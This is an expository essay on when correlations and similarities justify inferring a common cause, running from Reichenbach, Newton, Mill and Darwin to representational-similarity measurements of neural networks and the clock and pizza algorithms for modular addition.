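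The causal Markov condition also lets us calculate the probability of any combination of events by multiplying the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For example, the probability that the food is tainted, both actors fall ill and the understudy replaces the leading man is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.064, where the last factor is 1 because the understudy always replaces an ill leading man. The condition implies the general form of Reichenbach's principle, which says that if two variables in the graph correlate and neither causes the other, they have common causes in the graph that together screen them off.

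Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved a theorem in 1991 that seems to justify the causal Markov condition. Suppose that each variable is completely determined by its direct causes in the graph and an error term, which stands for all the influences left out. If the error terms are independent of one another, the condition must hold.

It is hard to explain why the error terms should be independent. The usual answer is that they will be if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. But this answer assumes Reichenbach's principle that things without a causal connection do not correlate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would therefore be circular to use the theorem to justify the principle.

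One also cannot assume that all background factors are independent. If a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time are tossed separately, their results are independent, but whether they match is correlated with the fair coin's result. The probability that the fair coin lands heads and the two match is 0.4, compared with 0.25 if landing heads and matching were independent. Arntzenius uses the same reasoning against proofs of the principle that assume all omitted factors are uncorrelated with one another.

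Papineau avoids the circle by making independence part of what causation is. On his account, X causes Y if X comes before Y in an ordered system of laws whose error terms are independent. Reichenbach's principle then follows for quantities that belong to such a system, which Venetian sea levels and British bread prices do not. This makes it clearer when the principle applies, but Papineau still has to show that such systems underlie all ordinary cases of causation. His main evidence is that physicists explain the one-way behaviour of heat with very similar structures.

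### Several graphs for the same correlations

Even if the causal Markov condition holds, correlations often do not reveal which graph is correct. Suppose X and Z correlate and Y screens them off. Three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

- X → Y → Z
- X ← Y ← Z
- X ← Y → Z

The graphs make different predictions about interventions. Changing X from outside would change Z only in the first, and changing Z would change X only in the second. No amount of data on how often the three occur together can distinguish the graphs, but knowing which of the three came first might.

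A more informative pattern occurs when X and Z are independent but become correlated once Y is fixed. The only graph of the three variables that fits this pattern is X → Y ← Z, in which Y is a shared effect. Pneumonia and broken legs formed this pattern, with hospital admission as the shared effect. Programs that infer causes from correlations search for such shared effects. Reichenbach had hoped to define the direction of causation by common causes, but a common cause produces the same pattern of screening off as a chain.

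Papineau gives a medical example. Suppose anxiety and body weight both correlate with high blood pressure but not with each other. The natural conclusion is that both cause high blood pressure, but this requires two further assumptions.

One assumption is that no common cause is missing from the data. Social class might cause both anxiety and high blood pressure without either affecting the other, and the three recorded variables would show exactly the same correlations. The other assumption, called faithfulness, is that causes do not cancel out. Suppose a contraceptive pill directly causes three extra blood clots among 10,000 women, but also prevents three clots by preventing 1,000 pregnancies that would each have carried a 0.3% risk of one. The pill and blood clots would then be uncorrelated, although the pill affects clotting in two ways. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but in a small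 sample, approximate cancellation can look the same.

Researchers disagree about how often they can rule out a missing common cause. Many epidemiologists and social scientists think that choosing variables carefully is often enough, while supporters of evidence-based medicine tend to trust only randomised trials. In a trial that assigned the pill at random, social class could not influence who took it. But the trial could still show no overall difference in blood clots if the pill's two effects cancelled out.

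## When does similarity justify inferring a single cause?

A correlation takes many observations to establish, but people often infer a cause from a similarity between just two things. If two patients have the same symptoms, or two species have the same arrangement of bones, it is natural to suppose that one cause explains both.

"The same cause" can mean a single shared origin or separate origins of the same kind. Suppose two people in a city fall ill with salmonella. If they ate at the same restaurant, their illnesses may share one origin. If each undercooked a chicken at home, the origins are separate but of the same kind. The same treatment would suit both patients either way, but closing a restaurant would help only if it was the source. The two claims also require different evidence. Finding the same species of bacterium in both patients supports the claim that their illnesses have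 the same kind of cause, while a rare mutation in both samples would point to a single source.

### Newton's second rule

Isaac Newton included a rule for such inferences in the *Principia*, his 1687 work on motion and gravity. The first version reads: "the causes assigned to natural effects of the same kind must be the same". He gave four examples:

- breathing in humans and in animals
- stones falling in Europe and in America
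- the light of a kitchen fire and of the sun
- the reflection of light by the Earth and by the planets

The rule concerns kinds of cause. A stone that falls in Europe need not share any history with one that falls in America.

Newton used the rule to argue for universal gravitation, as Biener explains in *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground. A force that weakens with the square of the distance should therefore be about 3,600 times weaker there, which matches the Moon's motion. Newton concluded that the force holding the Moon in orbit is the same one that makes stones fall. The moons of Jupiter and Saturn also orbit under forces that weaken with the square of the distance, and he concluded that these forces are of the same kind. Without such a rule, a critic could suppose that one force acts only on Jupiter's moons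 and a different one only on Saturn's.

Newton also argued that if gravity and the force on the Moon were separate, both would act on a stone near the ground, and it would fall twice as fast as it does. Biener replies that this assumes stones and the Moon consist of the same sort of matter, since otherwise the force on the Moon might not act on stones. He makes a similar point about the rule in general. People expect stones to fall for the same reason in Europe and America because they already believe the two are alike in the relevant ways. Newton himself held such beliefs largely because he thought God had made nature simple and orderly.

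Newton later softened the rule. According to *Rule II*, which compares successive versions of the text, he drafted an exception in the 1710s for cases where the phenomena clearly show different causes. He then crossed it out and wrote that the causes must be the same "so far as possible". Unlike the draft, the published phrase doesn't specify what would defeat the presumption that the causes are the same.

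Neither version would have saved Newton from error, because one of his four examples is false. A kitchen fire shines because fuel reacts with oxygen, and the sun shines because of nuclear fusion. Nothing Newton could observe revealed this difference.

### Plurality of causes

Newton's rule assumes unity of causes, meaning that similar effects have the same cause. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that this is not always true. The same effect can have different causes on different occasions, which he called plurality of causes. For example, many things can set a body in motion or kill a person.

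The plurality of causes undermines Mill's Method of Agreement, which looks for the one circumstance that all cases of an effect have in common. Suppose one person falls ill after eating salad, fish and rice, and another after eating salad, chicken and bread. Only the salad appears in both meals, but the fish may have poisoned one person and the chicken the other.

Mill's Method of Difference doesn't have this weakness. Suppose two otherwise similar people eat the same fish and rice, and only the one who also eats salad falls ill. These two cases are enough to show that the salad was at least part of the cause of that person's illness, but they don't show what causes other illnesses.

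The Method of Agreement gives stronger evidence when the cases are more varied. If ten patients ate ten meals with nothing in common except the salad, either the salad is connected with the illness or there are as many causes as meals. If half of all diners order salad, the chance that ten unrelated patients all did so is 1 in 1,024. Ten patients who had all eaten salad, fish and rice would be much less informative, because the fish would explain their illnesses equally well. Mill complained that people count cases without checking whether each new one rules anything out. Even with varied cases, the method can't distinguish a cause from another effect of the same cause, so he recommended confirming the result by the Method of Difference where possible.

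Sometimes the search for a common circumstance fails because there are several causes. Mill's example was heat, which can come from the sun, friction, percussion, electricity or chemical action. He added that these causes may have something in common, and that scientists of his day had come to think so about friction, percussion and chemical action. Similarly, the kitchen fire and the sun get their heat from different sources, but both shine because hot material glows. Whether their light has the same kind of cause therefore depends on how far back the explanation goes, which Newton's rule does not specify.

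### Common ancestry and the law of likelihood

Mill left the question of how many cases are enough to the theory of probability. In *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, Sober and Steel (2015) use probability to answer the related question of when a trait that two species share is evidence of a common ancestor.

Their answer relies on the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Here the hypotheses are common ancestry and separate ancestry. Sober and Steel prove that a shared trait always favours common ancestry if the trait is simply present or absent and five assumptions hold:

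1. Each species has the same chance of having the trait under both hypotheses.
2. Once the ancestors' states are fixed, the two species' traits are independent, and each depends only on that species' own ancestor.
3. None of the probabilities is 0 or 1.
4. If the species have separate ancestors, those ancestors' traits are independent of each other.
5. An ancestor's having the trait changes the chance of the trait in both species in the same direction.

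The proof extends Reichenbach's derivation of a correlation from a common cause, with the ancestor as the cause and the two species' traits as its effects. Its assumptions hold in the standard models of how such traits evolve, whether by natural selection or by chance, but they are not true by definition.

To calculate the strength of the evidence, Sober and Steel use a simple model that can be pictured as a lottery. From time to time, each line of descent draws a new state at random, and each draw produces the trait with probability p. The likelihood ratio is then

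LR = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · e^(−2rt),

where p is also the trait's long-run frequency, r is the rate of change, t is the time since the common ancestor, and e is about 2.718.

The last factor, e^(−2rt), is the probability that neither line has made a new draw since the ancestor. In that case, both species have the trait if the ancestor had it, which has probability p. Otherwise, the two states are independent, and the probability that both species have the trait is p², as under separate ancestry. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and dividing by p² gives the formula.

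Suppose rt is 0.5. A trait with a frequency of 0.01 gives a likelihood ratio of about 37, while one with a frequency of 0.5 gives about 1.4. If the ancestor is very recent, the ratio approaches 1/p, or 100 for the rare trait. This is why a rare mutation is such strong evidence in the salmonella case. For older ancestors, the ratio falls towards 1, and the shared trait eventually provides almost no evidence.

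Many weak similarities can together be strong evidence for common ancestry. If traits evolve independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ten shared traits with a frequency of 0.5 would give a ratio of about 23 in favour of common ancestry. But in the same model, each such trait that only one species has multiplies the ratio by 0.63, so ten matches and ten mismatches would favour separate ancestry by about 4 to 1. Someone who counts only the similarities will therefore infer common ancestry for almost any pair of species.

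A trait shared by more species is also stronger evidence of a single origin. With five species, a frequency of 0.5 and the same rt, the ratio lies between 5.4 and 10.9, depending on how the species branch from their ancestor. But the ratio compares one origin with five separate ones, so it does not rule out two origins.

The probability of common ancestry depends on its prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio. If the odds against it were 1,000 to 1 before anyone noticed the rare trait, a ratio of 37 would still leave them at about 27 to 1. Believing the hypothesis therefore requires either further evidence or a reason to think it was fairly plausible from the start.

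### Similarities that the environment would produce anyway

Charles Darwin thought that adaptive similarities, those that help organisms cope with similar conditions, were "almost valueless" for tracing descent. Whales and fish both have streamlined bodies because both swim, and swimming animals would tend to evolve this shape whatever their ancestors looked like. The shape therefore supports the claim that the same kind of cause was at work, but hardly supports a shared origin. (Whales and fish do have a common ancestor, but the evidence for it lies elsewhere.)

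Sober and Steel found that this reasoning is right for directional selection, which tends to make a trait more or less common, but not for stabilising selection, which keeps a trait as it is. The table applies their formulas to a trait that 10% of ancestors had. The rate of change is the same in every row except the one for stabilising selection, where it is half as high.

| How the trait evolves | Likelihood ratio for common ancestry |
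|---|---|
| Selection for the trait, towards a frequency of 90% | 1.2 |
| Chance alone | 4.3 |
| Stabilising selection | 6.5 |
| Selection against the trait, towards a frequency of 1% | 8.9 |

A trait shared by two species is especially good evidence of a common ancestor when selection works against the trait. If the species had separate ancestors, both ancestors would have had to start with the trait, instead of just one. A trait that selection favours is weaker evidence, because both species would probably have acquired it even from separate ancestors.

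Stabilising selection makes a shared trait stronger evidence of common ancestry because the trait is less likely to have changed since the ancestor. The trait is no rarer than it would be under chance alone, so the strength of the evidence depends on more than rarity. The effect can be large when a trait has many possible forms. With 100 equally common forms, halving the rate of change can multiply the likelihood ratio by up to 5.5.

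The genetic code, by which cells translate genes into proteins, is probably such a case. Nearly all organisms use the same code for the same purpose, yet biologists regard this similarity as strong evidence of common ancestry. The arrangement of bones that a human hand shares with a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin is probably another case. Sober and Steel think that stabilising selection may explain why both similarities are strong evidence. Their model represents this kind of selection in only one way, and they say that others need study.

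A similarity can even favour separate origins. Sober and Steel give the example of a trait with three forms, such as red, pink and white flowers. In the first species' line, red flowers evolve into pink ones, and in the second species' line, white flowers do. Flowers otherwise keep their colour. Ancestors are red 49% of the time, white 49% and pink 2%.

If the species have a common ancestor, both can be pink only if that ancestor was pink, which has a probability of about 0.02. If they have separate ancestors, each is pink with a probability of about 0.51, so both are pink with a probability of about 0.26. Pink flowers in both species therefore favour separate ancestry by about 13 to 1. The example violates the fifth assumption, because changing the ancestor from white to red makes pink more likely in one species and less likely in the other. It is artificial, but it shows that whether similarity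 supports a shared origin depends on how the trait changes.

### How Darwin used similarity

Sober attributed to Darwin the argument "similarity, ergo common ancestry", which he called modus Darwin. Helgeson (2016) argues in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered* that Sober's calculations do little to justify this argument and that Darwin seldom reasoned this way.

Real species rarely match exactly. Suppose a bone is 1 cm long in one species and 4 cm long in another. If the bone could have been anywhere from 1 to 10 cm long, Helgeson calculates that the 3 cm difference hardly favours either common or separate ancestry, given a moderate amount of time for evolution. If the range is 1 to 5 cm, the same difference favours separate ancestry, because even unrelated species would often be closer than that. If the range is 1 to 15 cm, it favours common ancestry. Helgeson sees no principled way to choose the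 range, since the animals that exist are not the only possible ones.

An exact match avoids part of this problem because it favours common ancestry whatever the range, but how strongly it does so still depends on the range. In Sober and Steel's model, with rt at 0.5, an exact match gives a ratio of 4.3 if there are 10 equally common forms and 8.0 if there are 20.

Whether an inexact match favours common ancestry also depends on how long the species have had to change. After a short time, descendants of one ancestor should still be nearly identical, so even a small difference favours separate ancestry. After a longer time, the same difference may favour common ancestry. Darwin's contemporaries could not estimate this time with any confidence, because respectable estimates of the age of geological eras differed by more than a factor of 100. The geologist Charles Lyell dated the start of the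 Cambrian period to 240 million years ago, while the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought the whole Earth was probably about a tenth of that age.

On Helgeson's reading, Darwin usually argued "greater similarity, ergo more recent ancestry". Darwin's remark about adaptive traits, for instance, comes from a discussion of how to classify species, where the question is which ones separated most recently. His argument from geography is also comparative. The agouti and the capybara, two South American rodents, resemble each other more than either resembles the beaver, and they live closer to each other than to the beaver. We would expect this if species that separated recently have had less time to change and to spread.

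This form of argument avoids both objections. Helgeson considered three species whose measurements differ by 3, 10 and 13 units and compared the three possible family trees. Every tree assumes a common ancestor, so nobody has to specify how far apart unrelated species might be. Stretching all the branches equally did not change which tree was best supported, but stretching only some of them can change it.

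An argument that assumes common ancestry cannot establish it by itself. According to Helgeson, Darwin's case rested on how well common descent explained the whole pattern of classification and geography. At least one passage, near the end of *On the Origin of Species*, fits Sober's reading better. In it, Darwin inferred from organisms' shared chemistry and cells that they all probably descended from one original form. He also warned that analogy "may be a deceitful guide", and Helgeson thinks Darwin did not take the argument very seriously.

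### Common origin inferences

In 2002, the historian and philosopher of science Michel Janssen described a more general pattern of argument, which he called the common origin inference. If a single structure or mechanism would explain several facts that would otherwise be a striking coincidence, one infers that it exists. For example, when the lights go out all over a city at once, people infer a power failure.

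One of Janssen's main examples is Copernicus's theory that the planets orbit the sun. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn occasionally appear to move backwards against the stars, but only when they are opposite the sun in the sky. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun. In the older theory, which put the Earth at the centre, astronomers had to build in each of these facts separately. In Copernicus's theory, they all follow from the Earth's place among the orbits. The outer planets seem to move backwards when the Earth overtakes them, and the inner planets stay near the sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's.

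Duerr and Wolf (2025) report in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints* that Janssen claimed that when we infer a common origin from similar facts, those facts support the conclusion exceptionally strongly. That support does not extend to every detail of the proposed mechanism. Janssen also used "origin" broadly. For example, in Einstein's special theory of relativity, moving objects of every material contract because of the structure of space and time, an explanation that Janssen later said is not causal. An inference to a common origin can therefore succeed without identifying a shared event or a common kind of cause.

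Scientists have also wrongly inferred a single cause from similarity. Eighteenth-century chemists noticed that metals share many properties that their ores lack. They concluded that all metals contain phlogiston, a substance they also used to explain burning, but phlogiston does not exist.

Norton (2025), in *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction*, traces this failure to the false assumption that compounds inherit their properties from their ingredients. Table salt is a counterexample, since it is a harmless seasoning made from sodium, which explodes in water, and chlorine, a poisonous gas. Lavoisier, who replaced phlogiston with oxygen in the theory of burning, made a similar mistake. He inferred that oxygen makes acids acidic, but hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen.

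The chemists were right that metals shine because of something they have in common, which is electrons that move freely through the material. The shared properties were good evidence of some common kind of cause, but poor evidence that the cause was a shared ingredient.

According to Norton, background facts alone determine whether similarity justifies inferring a single cause. No general rule can do so, because any rule that goes beyond the evidence will fail in some circumstances. Inferring a power failure when a city's lights go out together would be wrong if the residents had agreed to switch them off as a protest. A rule could make an exception for protests, but there would always be another case it did not cover.

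The person making the inference doesn't have to know the facts that justify it. Norton counts Newton's inferences about breathing and falling stones as successes, although Newton probably could not have described the facts that justified them. The inference from the kitchen fire to the sun failed because no such fact existed. Norton compares this to deductive logic, where people can reason validly without having heard of the rule they are following.

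This explains why the inferences succeeded or failed, but it wouldn't have helped Newton tell them apart, since all four may have seemed equally sound to him. Norton advises looking for the relevant facts instead of refining the rules of inference. When nobody knows those facts yet, a scientist can adopt a hypothesis provisionally, draw conclusions from it and look for independent support. Copernicus's theory had this provisional status for more than a century. In 1651, the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli listed 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against it, and considered the question undecided. Norton thinks Newton's physics settled it.

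### Believing a hypothesis and pursuing it

Duerr and Wolf argue that a common origin inference justifies pursuing a hypothesis, that is, developing and testing it. Believing the hypothesis requires stronger justification. Norton reports that Janssen himself now regards these inferences mainly as incentives for further research.

One objection from Duerr and Wolf is that Janssen relied on a small number of famous successes. We can't estimate how reliable the pattern is without also counting its failures, which include phlogiston and Lavoisier's theory of acids. They also object that people can judge which explanation is best only if they already know something about the field. A detective knows how people usually commit burglaries, but a scientist starting on a new subject often has no comparable knowledge.

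The standard for pursuing a hypothesis is lower than the standard for accepting it, because the decision to pursue it depends not only on how probable it is but also on what the research might yield and what resources it would need. A hypothesis that would explain several unconnected facts would be very valuable if true, and it often suggests what to test next. It can therefore be worth pursuing even if it is probably false.

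The possibility that two problems share a cause can be a good reason to look for more evidence, but not yet to accept that cause. This was the case with dark matter, unseen matter that astronomers know only through its gravity. In the 1930s, Fritz Zwicky found that galaxies in a cluster moved too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them together. Later observations showed that the outer parts of individual galaxies also rotated faster than their visible matter could explain. By the early 1970s, unseen matter could explain both findings, but there were several rival explanations and too little data to decide between them.

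The line between pursuit and belief is less sharp than this suggests. Facts that are much more probable under a single origin than under separate ones should raise one's confidence in the single origin at least somewhat. Duerr and Wolf accept that explanatory success can count as evidence, even early on, but they deny that a common origin inference is enough by itself to justify belief. Their position is most convincing when the hypothesis is new and nobody can say how probable the facts would be without it. In the power failure example, belief is reasonable immediately because everyone knows how rarely a whole city switches off its lights at once.

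### Where the two accounts conflict

Norton rejects using probabilities to make these judgements precise. He argues that subjective probabilities only express someone's prejudices, and that if the probabilities come from evidence, it would be better to examine that evidence directly, as the mathematics then adds little except a "smokescreen".

Part of this criticism does not apply to Sober and Steel. Norton's target is Bayesian analysis, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses as well as to observations. Sober and Steel use the law of likelihood, which requires only the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. For evolution, those probabilities come from assumptions about inheritance and selection, which are the sort of factual claims Norton considers essential. Norton can therefore agree with Sober and Steel that a shared trait is evidence only if certain things are true of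 how traits evolve.

Sober and Steel disagree with Norton about what justifies the inference. They treat the law of likelihood as a general principle and use facts about a field only to supply the numbers. Norton holds that no principle of inductive reasoning applies everywhere. Helgeson's objection about the range of bone lengths supports Norton, because it shows how a calculation can depend on a number that no fact supports. Anyone calculating a likelihood ratio for Newton's fire and sun from what people knew in 1687 would also have to rely on such a number.

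Where the facts are available, however, the mathematics can lead to conclusions that are hard to reach without it. One example is the difference between directional and stabilising selection. Darwin knew that whales and fish were poor evidence and that the bones of the hand were good evidence, but the claim that "adaptive traits are almost valueless" covers both kinds of selection. Few people would guess, as in the flower example, that a shared form could favour separate origins if it was very rare among ancestors.

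The two accounts also set different conditions for presuming a single cause. On the likelihood account, one has to name a rival hypothesis and show that the similarity is less probable under it than under a single cause. The similarity then favours a single cause only over that rival. On Norton's account, a true background fact has to connect such similarities with a single cause, and anyone who wants to show that the inference is sound has to identify that fact. The salmonella inspector could meet both conditions by establishing that the mutation is rare among strains in the city and that bacteria from a single source usually share their mutations. Newton's rule requires neither a rival nor a background fact, so it is at best a reason to investigate whether the causes are the same.

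## What does similarity show about how neural networks work?

Researchers who study neural networks also often draw inferences from similarity, but the similarity can have a source other than the one they infer. When two networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, researchers may infer that both work by the same mechanism. When similar inputs activate a unit, they may infer that the unit represents what those inputs have in common. When a model's output resembles a training example, they may infer that the example caused the output.

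### Measuring the similarity of representations

Two networks may have different numbers of units, so researchers usually can't compare them unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares how the networks arrange the same inputs. For each network, it measures the distance between the activity patterns that every pair of inputs produces. It then correlates the two lists of distances.

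Suppose three networks process pictures of a cat, a dog and a car. Network A has one unit, with activities of 0, 1 and 4 for the three pictures. Network B has two units, with activities of (0, 0), (3, 4) and (12, 16). Network C has one unit, with activities of 0, 1 and 40.

| Distance between | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 3 | 15 | 39 |
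| Cat and car | 4 | 20 | 40 |

Every distance in B is five times the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between A and B is 1, although no unit in B has the same activities as the corresponding unit in A. The correlation between A and C is 0.95.

A second measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares which inputs are closest to each other and ignores the exact distances. For each input, it finds the k closest inputs in each network and calculates the share that appear in both sets. With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the dog's is the cat and the car's is the dog in all three networks, so every pair of networks scores 1. A third common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), works like RSA but usually multiplies activity patterns together instead of measuring the distances between them.

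### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world. The paper compares 78 vision models with different designs, training goals and data. Models that performed well on many tasks arranged pictures in similar ways, while weaker models varied more.

The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether pictures that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

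Huh and colleagues attribute this to a common cause. Pictures and text both record the same world, so a model that learns either one well must capture some of that world's structure. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things on the wall of a cave. The researchers add that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so general-purpose models have fewer options, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They acknowledge that the convergence is limited because different senses can carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

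In earlier work that Huh and colleagues cite, researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. This is stronger evidence than similarity scores that the two models' representations are compatible, because the language model has to use the vision model's activity to produce its answers.

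### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two.

Width, the number of units in a layer, can affect measured similarity. For two unrelated representations, CKA is above zero and grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs. That ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the models studied, so the effect could be large. Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours, whatever their width.

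The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 comparisons, while models with twice as many layers give 1,152.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. Doing this many times gave a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

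(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. An original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's performance.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
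| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The convergence in neighbours remained, while most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Even over short distances, how far apart inputs were differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. They found the same pattern with videos, but only for the larger video models.

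This weaker hypothesis is compatible with a common cause in the world. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are also consistent with some wider convergence, and the researchers say only that they found little evidence for it. But shuffling the captions tests only whether the models agree more than unrelated models would. It can't identify the features that make them agree, so two models could have the same neighbours for different reasons.

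### Similar arrangements from different features

Suppose one network recognises objects by how shiny they are and another by their shape. If the shiny objects in a test set are mostly round and the dull ones are mostly not, both networks will arrange the objects in much the same way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested how similar these arrangements could be when networks rely on different features.

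In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise ten categories of ordinary pictures. Other networks were trained on the same pictures with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These networks learned to use only the pixel. They classified pictures perfectly when it was present and did little better than chance without it.

In one condition, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart in the picture. On pictures with the pixel, this pixel network was about as similar to the ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other. With the pixels in unrelated positions, the similarity was much lower. It was also low for every pixel network when the test pictures had no pixel.

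A repeat of the experiment used recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch was as similar to the monkeys' neurons as a network trained on the ordinary pictures. The monkeys can't have recognised objects by the patch, because the pictures they saw didn't have one.

These experiments show that high similarity doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism, but the researchers had to arrange the pixels deliberately. They argue that ordinary datasets can produce the same effect because categories form hierarchies. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture alike. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later abstract by the same group, recommends editing the pictures to separate such features, which is also the remedy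 for a suspected shortcut in a single model.

Similarity among the inputs can also make unrelated networks look alike. Two nearly identical pictures will usually produce similar activity in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two scrambled copies of a trained network by adding random noise to its weights. The first layers of the two copies had a similarity score (CKA) of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar pictures. After the researchers subtracted the part of the similarity predictable from the inputs, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

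When both networks process the same pictures, shuffling would not rule out similarity that comes only from the inputs, because it breaks the match between inputs as well as the match between representations. Comparing pictures with captions is less affected by this problem, because a picture and its caption share no pixels or words.

The score that counts as high also depends on the measure. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise until its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains scored close to the maximum. With CKA, the adjusted noise could still lack information about the monkeys' task that the recordings contained. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most, and the missing information can lie in other directions. Different measures also ranked the same models differently.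 *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) makes a related philosophical objection, that each measure picks out a different mechanism as shared and nothing in the method determines which one matters for recognising objects.

One possible standard for comparing a model with a brain is how well one animal's brain predicts another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) looks for the most restrictive type of map that can still accurately predict one animal's activity from another's. The same type of map then has to predict the animals' activity from the model's, and the model's from the animals'. In tests on simulated animals, very restrictive maps missed real similarities between matching layers, while very flexible ones made different layers look alike. Basing the standard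 on animals makes the choice of map less arbitrary, but a model can pass the test on one set of pictures and still use different features from the brain.

### Same function, different representation

So far, the problem has been that networks with different mechanisms can have similar representations. Networks that compute exactly the same function can also have very different ones. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for linear networks with two layers, whose output is W₂W₁x. Here x is the input, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. For any invertible matrix Q,

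(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so one can transform the hidden activity by Q and undo the change in the next layer without affecting the output.

Suppose two networks each add two numbers. The first copies the numbers into two hidden units and adds the units. The second does the same, except that it multiplies the first number by 10 before storing it and divides it by 10 before adding. Both give the same answer to every sum. In the first network's hidden units, the input (1, 1) is equally far from (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second's, it is ten times as far from (0, 1) as from (1, 0). So networks that behave identically can differ both in the distances between inputs and in which inputs are nearest to each other.

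Braun and colleagues found that, in general, the hidden activity of such networks can take almost any form. They chose weights that arranged a network's inputs in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, without changing its answers to any training image.

Some restrictions on the weights remove this freedom. All linear networks that solve a task with the smallest possible weights have the same similarities between inputs. The same is true of the networks least affected by random changes to their weights. Requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the input does not have this effect.

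The result suggests that networks might develop similar representations partly because they are trained in similar ways, with methods that favour small weights. The structure of the world, which determines what the networks have to learn, could also contribute. Convergence alone is therefore not evidence that networks have found the only good representation of reality, or even that they compute the same function, since later layers can use the same representation differently.

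### One task, two algorithms

To find out whether networks that behave the same way also use the same algorithm, it is easiest to study a task simple enough to analyse completely. One such task is modular addition, which is like adding on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They describe two algorithms, both of which begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

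The "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

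The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre of the clock at an angle of 15°. So does the midpoint between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The resulting score is

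|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the clock. The right answer scores 0.97 for 6 + 7 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. It scores 0 for 4 + 10 because 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line.

Zhong and colleagues used this distinction to identify the algorithms. In a network with constant attention, which can't use attention to multiply the inputs, the scores depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. When the researchers isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. A standard transformer's scores depended much less on the difference, as the clock formula predicts.

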